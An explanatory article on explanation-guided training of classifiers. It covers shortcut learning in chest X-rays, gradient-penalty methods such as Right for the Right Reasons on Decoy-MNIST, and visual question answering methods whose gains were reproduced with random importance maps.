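# Training models on explanations: better generalisation or better-looking saliency maps

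## What explanation-guided training is and how its success is judged

Explanation-guided training is a group of machine-learning methods in which a model learns from both labels and information about which evidence should decide each label. This information might be an outline around the object in a photograph, the phrases a reader highlighted in a film review, or a written line of reasoning for a language model. Other names for the approach are explanation regularisation, learning from explanations and model guidance. Its usual purpose is to stop a model from relying on features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. How often it does so is an open question, because training can make a model's explanations more like the human ones without changing its decisions much.

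### A shortcut in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) only 1.2%. That gap alone is worth a great deal to a classifier. A rule that ignores the image and ranks patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random pneumonia image gets a higher score than a random image without pneumonia, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

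A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone, where knowing the hospital gives no help. On images from a third system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. So a good part of the 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart. To test this, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at each, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

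Zech and colleagues trained a separate network only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from the two hospitals. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. These heatmaps came from the hospital detector, although people often retell the story as one about a pneumonia detector that reads the token. The heatmaps also showed that, in a sample of NIH images, about 36 of the 49 regions of a typical image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have removed the information that identified the hospital.

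The problem extends beyond pneumonia. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospitals.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails when conditions change. Its toy example shows why labels cannot rule out shortcuts. A small network learned to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. It did well on new images with the same layout but performed at chance when the layout changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. At least three rules fit the training labels perfectly: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the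 moons were smaller. All three would also fit more images of the same sort, including a test set split off at random from the same data, so the labels could not identify shape as the intended rule.

One remedy is more varied data, and the other is more information about each example. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, point out that the first may be impractical in fields such as healthcare, and they pursue the second.

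### The origin in highlighted words

The idea predates the popularity of deep learning. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) reasoned that a person who labels a film review as positive or negative has to find reasons in the text anyway, and may as well highlight them. They wanted models to learn more from fewer labelled documents and were not concerned with shortcuts. One of the three researchers highlighted phrases in 1,800 reviews, about eight or nine in each.

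For every highlighted phrase they made a contrast document, a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which here amounts to one weight per word and a sum. Besides the usual requirement to get the label right, training added a condition for each contrast document:

$$y\,(w\cdot x - w\cdot v) \ge \mu$$

Here $x$ is the original review, $v$ the contrast document, $w$ the list of word weights, $y$ the label (+1 or −1) and $\mu$ a margin. The classifier has to be more confident about the full review than about the copy without the phrase. Training allowed violations of the margin but penalised them, as it did for the ordinary labels. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. With highlights on only half of those reviews, it was 91.7%. Highlighting roughly doubled the time most annotators spent on each review.

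### Attribution methods

With one weight per word, anyone can read off what the classifier uses. A deep network has no such list, and researchers estimate one with an attribution method, which gives each input feature a score for its influence on the output. Call the model's score for class $c$ on input $x$ by the name $S_c(x)$. The common methods are these:

- Input gradient: the size of the derivative $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, that is, how strongly the score reacts to a very small change in feature $i$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image networks and called the result a saliency map.
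- Input times gradient: the same derivative, with its sign, multiplied by the feature's own value $x_i$.
- Attention weights: the proportions in which an attention layer mixes information from different words or image patches. Some researchers read a large weight on a word as a sign of its influence.
- Grad-CAM: a coarse heatmap from a late layer of an image network. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) sets out the steps, it weights each of the layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score, adds the maps up and keeps the positive part.
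- Occlusion: the drop in $S_c$ when a grey patch or a zero replaces part of the input.
- LIME: a simple linear model, fitted to the network's scores on many copies of one input with random parts blanked out. Its coefficients are the attribution.
- SHAP: a similar procedure with weights from cooperative game theory, which approximates a feature's average contribution over all combinations of the other features.

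These methods measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. If 1,000 is put into the first and 10 into the second, input times gradient and occlusion with a zero both give 1,050 and 100. The gradient is higher for the second investment because an extra pound there adds more capital, while the other two methods score the first higher because it contributes more to the total.

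### The loss and its two families

Most methods fit one template, which Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, take from an earlier survey of the field:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(f(x), y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{expl}}(A(f,x,y), E)$$

The task loss compares the model's prediction $f(x)$ with the label $y$, as in ordinary training. The explanation loss is large when $A$, the attribution that the chosen method computes for this model and input, disagrees with $E$, the human rationale. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the explanation loss relative to the task loss. At zero, training is ordinary, while a very high value may produce better-placed heatmaps but fewer correct labels. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes versions with a further term that favours simple or readable explanations. Because training uses gradient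 descent, $A$ normally has to be differentiable. This is one reason the guided attribution method, meaning the one inside the loss, is so often the input gradient or Grad-CAM, while occlusion, LIME and SHAP are mostly used for checks after training.

Take a chest X-ray with the metal token in its corner, and an irrelevance mask $m$ that is 1 on the token's pixels and 0 on all others. An attribution-constraining objective leaves the picture alone and penalises attribution under the mask, for instance with

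$$\sum_i \left(m_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

which is close to the form that started the neural-network line of this work in 2017. An input-changing objective puts noise or flat grey where the token was and trains the model to give the changed picture the same label:

$$L_{\text{task}}(f(x + \epsilon\odot m),\, y)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\odot$ multiplies it by the mask pixel by pixel, so that the lungs stay untouched. This second term takes the place of $L_{\text{expl}}$ in the template, although it contains no attribution. The mask is the same in both cases. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, draw a similar line for systems in which a user corrects a model's explanations: the correction can go into the loss function or into the dataset. The contrast documents of 2007 are an early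 input-changing method.

The gradient penalty constrains the slope of the model's output at a training image, whereas training on the changed picture constrains the output itself at a different point.

### Four questions about a trained model

Dembinsky and colleagues measure four things separately that earlier work often ran together.

1. Is the model accurate when the shortcut is gone? The test needs data in which the cue is absent or falls at random. Researchers call the result out-of-distribution accuracy; where they can sort the test data into subgroups, they may report worst-group accuracy, usually for the group in which the shortcut misleads.
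2. Which evidence does the model rely on? Here the experimenter changes one piece of evidence and holds the rest fixed, or gives the model an image that contains only the shortcut or only the object.
3. Is its attribution plausible? This is agreement with the human rationale, for example the share of the total attribution that lies inside the marked region.
4. Is its attribution faithful? A usual test deletes features in order of their scores. If the attribution reflects what the output depends on, deleting the top-ranked features should change the prediction early, and deleting the bottom-ranked ones should leave it alone for a long time.

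The last two are easy to confuse. If a pneumonia detector relies on the token, a heatmap that highlights the token is faithful but implausible, and it is also the most useful heatmap for that model.

An invented example with two features shows how far the four answers can come apart. Let $x_1$ be the lung finding (+1 if present, −1 if absent) and $x_2$ the token (1 or 0). In the training data every pneumonia image has both and every healthy image has neither. A score above zero means pneumonia. Consider three models:

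- Linear: $S = x_1 + 4x_2 - 2$
- Bent: $S = x_1 + 4(3x_2^2 - 2x_2^3) - 2$
- Lung-only: $S = 3x_1$

The expression in the bent model's brackets equals 0 when $x_2$ is 0 and 1 when $x_2$ is 1, so the bent model gives every possible image the same score as the linear model. Unlike the linear model, it is flat in $x_2$ at those two values.

| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with the token at random | Gradient on lung finding | Gradient on token | Drop in score when the token goes from a pneumonia image |
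|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 50% | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Bent | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Lung-only | 100% | 100% | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All three models give the same scores on the training data, +3 and −3, so the labels cannot distinguish them. The linear model relies on the token, and its gradient shows this. The bent model relies on the token just as much, since removing it from a pneumonia patient's image lowers the score from +3 to −1. Yet its gradient lies entirely on the lung finding, as a radiologist would want. A gradient penalty on the token is 16 per image for the linear model and 0 for the bent model, even though the two make the same decisions.

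Training on images with the token removed or added would expose the bent model, because it gets those images wrong. Very faint noise on the token wouldn't expose it, because the curve is almost flat near both ends. An objective that changes the input therefore has to change it enough to affect the model's output.

Ordinary training can produce a model like the bent one, even though that one looks contrived. Heo and colleagues trained a three-layer network on points in a plane, with a penalty on the gradient with respect to the irrelevant coordinate. That gradient was close to zero at the training points, but the boundary between the classes still curved with the irrelevant coordinate.

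### Where a gain in accuracy can come from

There are three possible interpretations if a guided model does better than an unguided one once the shortcut is gone. The most natural is that the explanations shifted the model to the right evidence, and the other two are more mundane.

One is smoothing. A penalty on gradients under the mask falls when the model becomes less sensitive to the token, but also when it becomes less sensitive to every input. Halving every number in the linear model above cuts the penalty from 16 to 4 without changing any decision. Heo and colleagues report that gradient penalties have this side effect in practice when the attribution scores are not properly normalised. In a real network, unlike in the linear model, smoothing can change test accuracy, sometimes for the better, wherever the mask is placed.

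The remaining possibility is that training changed in a way unrelated to what the explanations contain. An extra loss term can reduce overfitting. Altered copies of the images add training examples. A search over five values of $\lambda$ gives the guided model five chances at a good score, while the baseline may have had one.

A random-explanation control tests whether a gain comes from the content of the explanations rather than from the added loss or extra tuning. The experimenter repeats the training with the same loss and the same amount of tuning, but uses meaningless explanations, such as randomly placed masks of the same size or rationales that belong to other images. The content mattered if the gain disappears, but not if it survives. The comparison also needs an unguided baseline, because random explanations can do harm. In chest X-rays, for example, a real mask might beat a random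 one only because the random one hid the lungs.

The control can't separate smoothing from the other side effects, because both would still appear under it. To distinguish them, one can measure how sensitive the model is to the relevant features before and after training. If that sensitivity fell as much as sensitivity to the masked features, smoothing is the more likely cause. Passing the control also doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the shortcut, which has to be tested directly.

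The film-review result lacks such a control. Zaidan and colleagues found that classifiers trained on reviews with the highlighted phrases removed did much worse, so the phrases held real evidence. But they report no run in which the contrast documents had randomly chosen phrases removed instead. Some of the 3.7 points could therefore have come from adding constraints, regardless of which phrases were removed. It seems unlikely that all of them did, though the experiment doesn't rule it out.

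Plausibility has its own problem, which Dembinsky and colleagues connect with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. In a model trained only on labels, a heatmap that highlights the lungs is some evidence that the model uses the lungs, because the training did not reward such a heatmap directly. Once the heatmap is part of the loss, gradient descent will take any route that improves it, including routes like the bent model's. The heatmap therefore loses much of its value as evidence, especially when it comes from the attribution method that was guided in training.

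Checking a model with a different attribution method is therefore more informative than checking it again with the one used in training. Friedrich and colleagues did this with photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain a patch that tends to appear with harmless lesions. Training penalised Grad-CAM attributions on the patch, and the score for focus on the wrong region fell from 35.2% to 0.9% when measured with Grad-CAM. It fell from 63.6% to 34.7% when measured with LIME on the same models. Test accuracy was 88.4% before and after.

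## A gradient penalty on images with a planted cue

The film-review classifier of 2007 had one weight per word, which made it easy to train on highlighted phrases. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, extended the idea to any model whose output is differentiable with respect to its input, including neural networks. A person marks the features that should not matter, and training penalises the model's gradient with respect to them. They reasoned that if an explanation faithfully describes what a model does, correcting the explanation should correct the model. They tested this mostly on data in which they had planted a misleading cue, so that they could break its link to the label at test time and measure the effect on accuracy.

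### The loss

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\left(m_{nd}\,\frac{\partial q_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2, \qquad q_n = \sum_k \log\hat y_{nk}$$

Here $n$ runs over the training examples, $d$ over the input features and $k$ over the $K$ classes. The $\theta_i$ are the network's weights, and $q_n$ is the sum of the network's log-probabilities for all the classes on example $n$.

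The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Since $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, each example contributes minus the logarithm of the probability $\hat y$ that the network gives to the correct class. This contribution is 0.11 when the probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

The second term uses the irrelevance mask $m$. It squares the derivative of $q_n$ with respect to each feature that the mask marks. Ross and colleagues explain in their conference slides that if someone has marked a feature irrelevant, the loss should penalise how much the prediction changes when that feature changes.

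The sum of the log probabilities over all classes equals, up to sign, $K$ times the cross-entropy between a uniform guess and the prediction, and the slides describe it as the distance from total uncertainty. With two classes, if $s$ is the network's score and $\hat y$ the probability it yields for one class, the derivative of the summed logs is $(1-2\hat y)\,\partial s/\partial x$, while the derivative of the probability itself is $\hat y(1-\hat y)\,\partial s/\partial x$. At $\hat y = 0.99$, the factors multiplying $\partial s/\partial x$ are −0.98 and 0.0099. A penalty on the plain probability would therefore almost vanish on examples that the network classifies with confidence, which are usually most of them by the end of training. Ross and colleagues report that the log version worked best.

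The third term is weight decay, for which they set $\lambda_2$ to 0.0001. It keeps the weights small and makes the network's function smoother. Heo and colleagues later showed that the gradient penalty depends on such smoothing.

Ross and colleagues decided against also encouraging large gradients on the relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient far from the boundary between two classes. The second term disappears if the mask is 0 everywhere. With a mask of 1 everywhere, the term uses no human knowledge and only smooths the model, by penalising sensitivity to every feature equally. Drucker and Le Cun had found in 1992 that this can improve generalisation by itself.

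They also considered changing the inputs, but objected that someone has to decide how to perturb each kind of data, whereas a gradient needs no such decision. They thought it risky to delete the marked features, since people mark imprecisely, and preferred a penalty that discourages the use of a feature without forbidding it.

$\lambda_1$ is hard to choose by the usual method of comparing accuracy on held-out data, because those data contain the same shortcut and the best score may go to the model that uses it most. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In their test, being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but at a much higher value the penalty outweighed the labels and the network did no better than chance. They set $\lambda_1$ to 1,000 in most experiments, and always used a small network with two hidden layers of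 50 and 30 units.

### Gradients instead of LIME

LIME, the obvious way to explain a single prediction in 2017, runs the network many times for each explanation, and a training loss needs a new explanation for every example on every pass through the data. On a laptop, explaining one 784-pixel digit took 1.54 seconds with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with the gradient. For a training set of 60,000 images, that is nearly 26 hours per pass with LIME and less than three seconds with the gradient. Ross and colleagues say the timings only give a sense of scale, but the difference is so large that the gradient is almost certainly the only one of the two fast enough to use in a loss.

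They also checked whether input gradients, which take less computation than LIME, give similar explanations, partly with posts from two internet newsgroups, one on atheism and one on Christianity. The network received each post as 5,000 word scores and told the groups apart with 94% accuracy. The gradient picked out all the words that LIME did, with similar weights, and some others. Both methods showed the network using "church" as evidence for the Christian group, which is sensible, but also treating the irrelevant word "edu" as evidence for the atheist group. In very long posts, LIME missed many words that the gradient identified, possibly because its random deletions never reached some of them. This test used no planted cue or mask, so it is evidence only about the explanations.

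On images of digits, LIME had the advantage of showing that the main body of the digit mattered, because it removes whole chunks at a time. The gradient mostly showed where adding or extending a stroke would change the answer.

### What the penalty did to accuracy

The simplest dataset, Toy Color, has images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. In the other class neither is true, so either rule is enough to classify an image. Networks trained without the penalty learned the corner rule at every restart. When a mask penalised gradients on the corners, they switched to the top-row rule, and at intermediate penalty strengths they used a mixture of the two. The switch required annotations on roughly 1,000 images, about 5% of the data, or on only 50 if every training batch included some annotated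 images.

Ross and colleagues inferred this switch from the gradients, which the loss had corrected, so by itself it is weak evidence that the decisions changed. A second experiment on the same images provides better evidence because it measures accuracy. The network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% without a mask, but fewer than 100 with a mask on everything except the corners. The most informative comparison is between two small masks. Penalising the three top-row pixels improved accuracy for a given amount of data, while penalising the four corners reduced it until the training set was large enough. The masks are nearly the same size and the loss is the same, so a general side effect of the penalty should have pushed both results in the same direction. This makes the comparison close to a random-explanation control. The top-row rule may simply be harder to learn than the corner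 rule, because three different colours can occur in 24 arrangements and four matching corners in only four.

Iris-Cancer combines two standard datasets. Each of its 100 records has 30 measurements of a tumour and four of an iris flower whose species corresponds to the tumour's class. Unguided networks had an average accuracy of 92% over 350 random splits, which fell to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test data. Networks trained with a mask on the four flower features had almost the same accuracy with and without them. The fall in accuracy shows that the unguided networks used the flower measurements, so it can be used to check the explanations. The gradients showed this use, but LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the tumour records.

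Decoy-MNIST is the best-known of these experiments. MNIST is a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and the small network scored 96% on its test images. Ross and colleagues added a 4-by-4-pixel grey patch to a randomly chosen corner of every image. In training, the patch's shade was $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so a 0 had a white patch and a 9 had a nearly black one. At test time the shade was random. The unguided network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. It still beat the 10% expected from guessing because it had also learned something about the digits. When a mask marked the patch in every training image, test accuracy returned to the network's level on ordinary MNIST.

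That result does not depend on any heatmap. Accuracy with a random patch directly measures whether the patch still misleads the network, and it rose by about 40 points. The experiment compared the correct mask with no mask and had no control with misplaced masks. Even so, it is hard to see how general smoothing could bring accuracy to the score for clean images, since it would also weaken the response to the digit. The larger reservation is that the cue was easy to mask, because it sat in one small area whose exact position was known for every image. In the chest X-rays of Zech and colleagues, most regions of a typical image were enough to identify the hospital, and a mask over all of those would also cover the lungs.

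Later papers use the name Decoy-MNIST for other datasets, so their results are hard to compare. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a patch in all four corners, and an unguided network still scores 72.5% on that version. Heo and colleagues place a coloured decoy beside the digit and randomly swap their positions. On their version, the gradient penalty reduced the network's response to the digit as well as to the decoy, probably because it smoothed too much.

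### "Find another explanation"

Often nobody knows which features are irrelevant. For this case Ross and colleagues propose a search in which each model supplies the mask for the next:

1. Train a network without a mask.
2. For each training example, find the features whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one, and set the mask to 1 on them. With $c = 0.67$ this usually marks 2–5% of the features.
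3. Train a new network with that mask, so that it is penalised for relying on the same features.
4. Add its own strongest features to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

The result is a series of models that fit the training data for different reasons, from which an expert chooses.

On Toy Color the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. With neither rule available, the third did no better than chance, but the penalty had by then risen to a million, which may partly explain the low accuracy. On Iris-Cancer the first network relied on the flowers, while the later ones had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. On Decoy-MNIST one repetition was enough to recover the accuracy on clean digits, though some networks were using the patch again by the last repetition. On the newsgroup posts the important words changed from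 round to round and test accuracy was unstable.

The procedure cannot determine which model is right, because they all fit the training data, whether they rely on the patch or the digit. Someone who knows the subject still has to recognise that the patch is irrelevant. This takes less work than marking every image but requires the same kind of knowledge.

The search also stops at once in a simple case from Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018). The data are points in a plane, with both coordinates positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either coordinate alone separates the classes, but a network tends to learn a diagonal boundary that uses both. Both coordinates then have large gradients everywhere, so the mask fills up after one round and every later model gets a uniform gradient penalty. Ross instead trains several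 networks together and penalises the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. On the same points, this produced one horizontal and one vertical boundary.

In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) trained sets of networks in this way on the half of the points nearest the centre of each dataset. They then tested them on the outer half, which was unlike the training data. The gain varied a good deal between datasets. On a standard set of radar readings, the AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.87 for sets of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On sonar readings, both scored 0.81.

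Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), who devised the angle penalty, describe in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* two ways that networks trained on images can satisfy it without learning different rules. Networks can put very large gradients on pixels that never change in the data, and these gradients largely determine the angle without losing accuracy. Or they can use alternate pixels, so that their gradients are at right angles although they all respond to the same object. Such superficial satisfaction is a concern for every objective of this kind.

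### A shortcut with zero gradient

The original penalty has a comparable gap, which one feature is enough to show. Let the shortcut $x_2$ be −1 or +1 and always equal to the label, and let the model's output be

$$g(x_2) = \frac{3x_2 - x_2^3}{2}, \qquad g'(x_2) = \frac{3\,(1 - x_2^2)}{2}$$

This is the curve of the bent model in the previous section, rescaled to run from −1 to +1.

| $x_2$ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
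|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output $g$ | −1 | −0.6875 | 0 | 0.6875 | 1 |
| Slope $g'$ | 0 | 1.125 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0 |

Training examples exist only at the two ends, where the slope is zero, so the penalty is zero. It is also zero for the summed log-probabilities of the actual loss, because their derivative contains $g'(x_2)$ as a factor. Yet the output moves from −1 to +1 with the shortcut alone. The change between two points is the slope added up along the whole way between them,

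$$g(1) - g(-1) = \int_{-1}^{1} g'(t)\,dt = 2,$$

and the penalty looks at the slope in just the two places where it contributes nothing.

The straight line $h(x_2) = x_2$ gives the same outputs as $g$ on all the training data. If the output is the score $s$ of a two-class model, both have a cross-entropy of 0.31 per example. With $\lambda_1$ at 1,000, the gradient penalty adds 214 per example to the line's loss and nothing to $g$'s. The penalty is also zero for a model that ignores $x_2$, but if that model has no other feature to use, its cross-entropy is 0.69. Leaving weight decay aside, $g$ therefore has a lower loss than the model that ignores the shortcut, even though $g$ still uses it. This advantage can disappear if a genuine feature predicts the label perfectly, but it returns when the genuine feature is noisier than the shortcut, as it often is in practice.

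A zero gradient at every data point thus doesn't imply that the output is independent of the feature. The example doesn't show whether training leads a network to a curve like $g$. Weight decay discourages sharp bends, and because Decoy-MNIST has ten shades of grey, a network would need to be flat at ten values and climb between them. The recovered test accuracy is good evidence that the networks there had not learned such a curve, because a network that still used the patch in this way would have failed on random shades. However, the small network of Heo and colleagues in the previous section did behave somewhat like $g$. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) respond to this problem in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* by penalising the gradient throughout a neighbourhood of each example.

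### Ross on first-order explanations

Ross calls input gradients "first-order explanations" because they describe the straight line that best approximates the model at one point. He considers them necessarily faithful to the model. This is true for $g$ in a narrow sense, because the gradient at $x_2 = 1$ correctly shows that a tiny change does nothing. But it gives no information about a change to −1, the change that would matter to a user. Ross does acknowledge in his thesis that gradient methods are limited by their locality, and that gradients can be zero far from the boundary even for features that matter.

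He also saw this happen in a network with ten hidden units, which he trained on a problem with two input features, using a gradient penalty on both. When the penalty was much larger than the cross-entropy, the gradient went to zero in some places, usually near the edges of the data, and the boundary took on strange shapes. A penalty on the second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes, gave wider and flatter boundaries without this trouble. It would also penalise $g$, whose second derivative, $-3x_2$, has size 3 at both training values. But it multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of input features, which is more than 150,000 for ordinary photographs. It also doesn't rule out the problem in principle, because the curve $(15x_2 - 10x_2^3 + 3x_2^5)/8$ runs from −1 to +1 too, and its first and second derivatives are both zero at the two ends.

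His other complaint is that the people who write the masks think in terms of objects and properties, while a gradient penalty needs a list of pixels. The grey patch was easy to mark, but colour is harder because a digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) tested the squared-gradient penalty on digits whose colour was the shortcut, and accuracy was no better than random guessing (10%). The paper's own method, which penalises the contribution of groups of features, reached 31.0%.

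Ross suggested moving the penalty from pixels to concepts. He made images of white squares in which small squares always had a dark background and large squares a light one. An ordinary network used both cues and scored about 75% on each of two test sets, one where only size still predicted the label and one where only background did. He then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them, to represent size and background in separate numbers. He trained two classifiers on those numbers, with the penalty on the angle between their gradients. Each scored almost perfectly on a different test set and at chance on the other. However, he had to tell the autoencoder which two properties to separate.

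## Visual question answering: human attention maps against random ones

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a photograph. Its best-known shortcut is in the wording of the question, so a mask over the photograph cannot cover it, as one could cover the grey corner patch in Decoy-MNIST. Researchers therefore encouraged large gradients on the parts of the image that people found relevant, an approach Ross and colleagues had decided against in 2017, hoping that models would then rely less on the question. In 2019 two such methods gained between seven and ten percentage points on the standard benchmark. A year later another group obtained the same gains with random maps instead of human ones.

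### A benchmark on which guessing fails

In the usual training data, about 40% of questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis". A model can learn this and do well without using the photograph. To expose such guessing, Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the VQA v2 dataset into VQA-CP in 2018. CP stands for "changing priors", meaning that how often each answer occurs for a given type of question differs between training and test. For example, "tennis" might be the most common answer to "what sport" questions in training and "volleyball" in the test (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019, *Taking a HINT*). For yes/no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" in the test.

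Both 2019 methods start from a network called UpDn ("bottom-up top-down"). An object detector proposes boxes in the photograph, typically 36, and describes each with a list of 2,048 numbers. An attention layer then weights the boxes by their relevance to the question, and the last layers combine the weighted sum with the question to score the possible answers. Because the question reaches the last layers directly, the network can answer from the question alone. In tests by Selvaraju and colleagues, UpDn scored 62.85% on VQA v2 and 39.49% on VQA-CP.

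### Two ways to align a model's regions with human ones

HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, uses maps from an earlier experiment in which people saw a blurred photograph and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. Such maps existed for about 6% of the data. Each box gets a human importance score, $E_{\text{in}}/(E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}})$, from the average intensity of the map inside and outside the box. A box three times as intense as its surroundings scores 0.75. The network's own importance score for box $r$ is the gradient of the correct answer's score $o$, summed over the numbers $P^r_i$ that describe the box:

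$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P^r_i}$$

The two scores have different scales, so HINT compares only their order. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of all pairs of boxes that the network ranks in the opposite order from people. The loss is

$$L = \sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal S} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

with $\lambda$ at 10. (Here $\lambda$ multiplies the task loss, not the explanation loss.) Selvaraju and colleagues trained UpDn in the ordinary way first and then fine-tuned it with this loss. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.49% to 46.73%, and on VQA v2 from 62.85% to 63.38%.

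They also applied the same ranking loss to the attention weights instead of the gradients, and accuracy on VQA-CP stayed at 39.37%. They attribute this to the layers after the attention layer, which can still discard its output. They checked this by occluding one box at a time. The occlusion scores had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the attention weights, compared with 0.48 with the gradients.

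HINT made the gradients only slightly more like the human maps, raising the rank correlation from −0.09 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate experiment on image captions, 42 crowd workers compared heatmaps from models with and without HINT. They found the HINT model more reasonable in 49.9% of cases and the ordinary one in 33.1%. Yet the standard score for caption quality barely changed, going from 0.90 to 0.92 on a split with changed object combinations and from 1.06 to 1.04 on the usual split.

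Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed a different problem. Asked what a man is eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, although the banana in the picture was the most influential region for both "hot dog" and the correct answer. Making the banana matter more doesn't help if it also supports the wrong answer. Their method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), therefore has two losses. Write $S(a,v)$ for the summed gradient of answer $a$ with respect to box $v$, $a^*$ for the correct answer and $I$ for a set of six boxes that probably includes the relevant object. The first loss is

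$$L_{\text{infl}} = \min_{v_i\in I}\sum_{v_j\notin I}\max\big(S(a^*,v_j) - S(a^*,v_i),\,0\big)$$

It is zero if at least one box in the set influences the correct answer as much as every box outside it. This is a weaker demand than HINT's full ranking. The second loss takes the box $v^*$ that achieves this minimum and up to five wrong answers, the set $B$, that the model currently prefers to the correct one:

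$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a\in B} w(a)\,\big(S(a,v^*) - S(a^*,v^*)\big)$$

It lowers the influence of the banana on "hot dog" relative to its influence on "banana". The weight $w(a)$ is small for near-synonyms, so "cattle" hardly counts as a mistake when the correct answer is "cow".

Training with boxes chosen from written human explanations, which covered about 5% of the data, raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.7% to 49.45%. Training with the first loss alone gave 47.8%. On 35.5% of all test questions, the ordinary model gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to the key box than the correct answer was. SCR reduced that share to 19.6%.

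Wu and Mooney also tried a version without human explanations, filling the set $I$ with objects mentioned in the question or answer. It scored 48.47%, so the human explanations accounted for about one point of the nearly ten-point gain. This suggests that the exact regions mattered little, although it is not a random-explanation control, because a noun in the question is often a good clue to the relevant object.

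### The same gains from random maps

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran the missing control. ("Visual grounding" means basing an answer on the image regions it refers to.) They fine-tuned UpDn with HINT and SCR on four kinds of importance scores:

- human scores $S_h$, as in the original methods;
- irrelevant scores, $1 - S_h$, which reward the model for relying on whatever people ignored;
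- fixed random scores between 0 and 1, drawn once for each box;
- variable random scores, drawn again on every pass through the data.

The table gives their mean accuracies over five runs, in per cent. UpDn without such supervision scored 84.0 on the VQA-CP training questions, 40.1 on the VQA-CP test questions and 64.4 on VQA v2.

| Importance scores | HINT: VQA-CP training | HINT: VQA-CP test | HINT: VQA v2 | SCR: VQA-CP training | SCR: VQA-CP test | SCR: VQA v2 |
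|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| Fixed random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Variable random | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |

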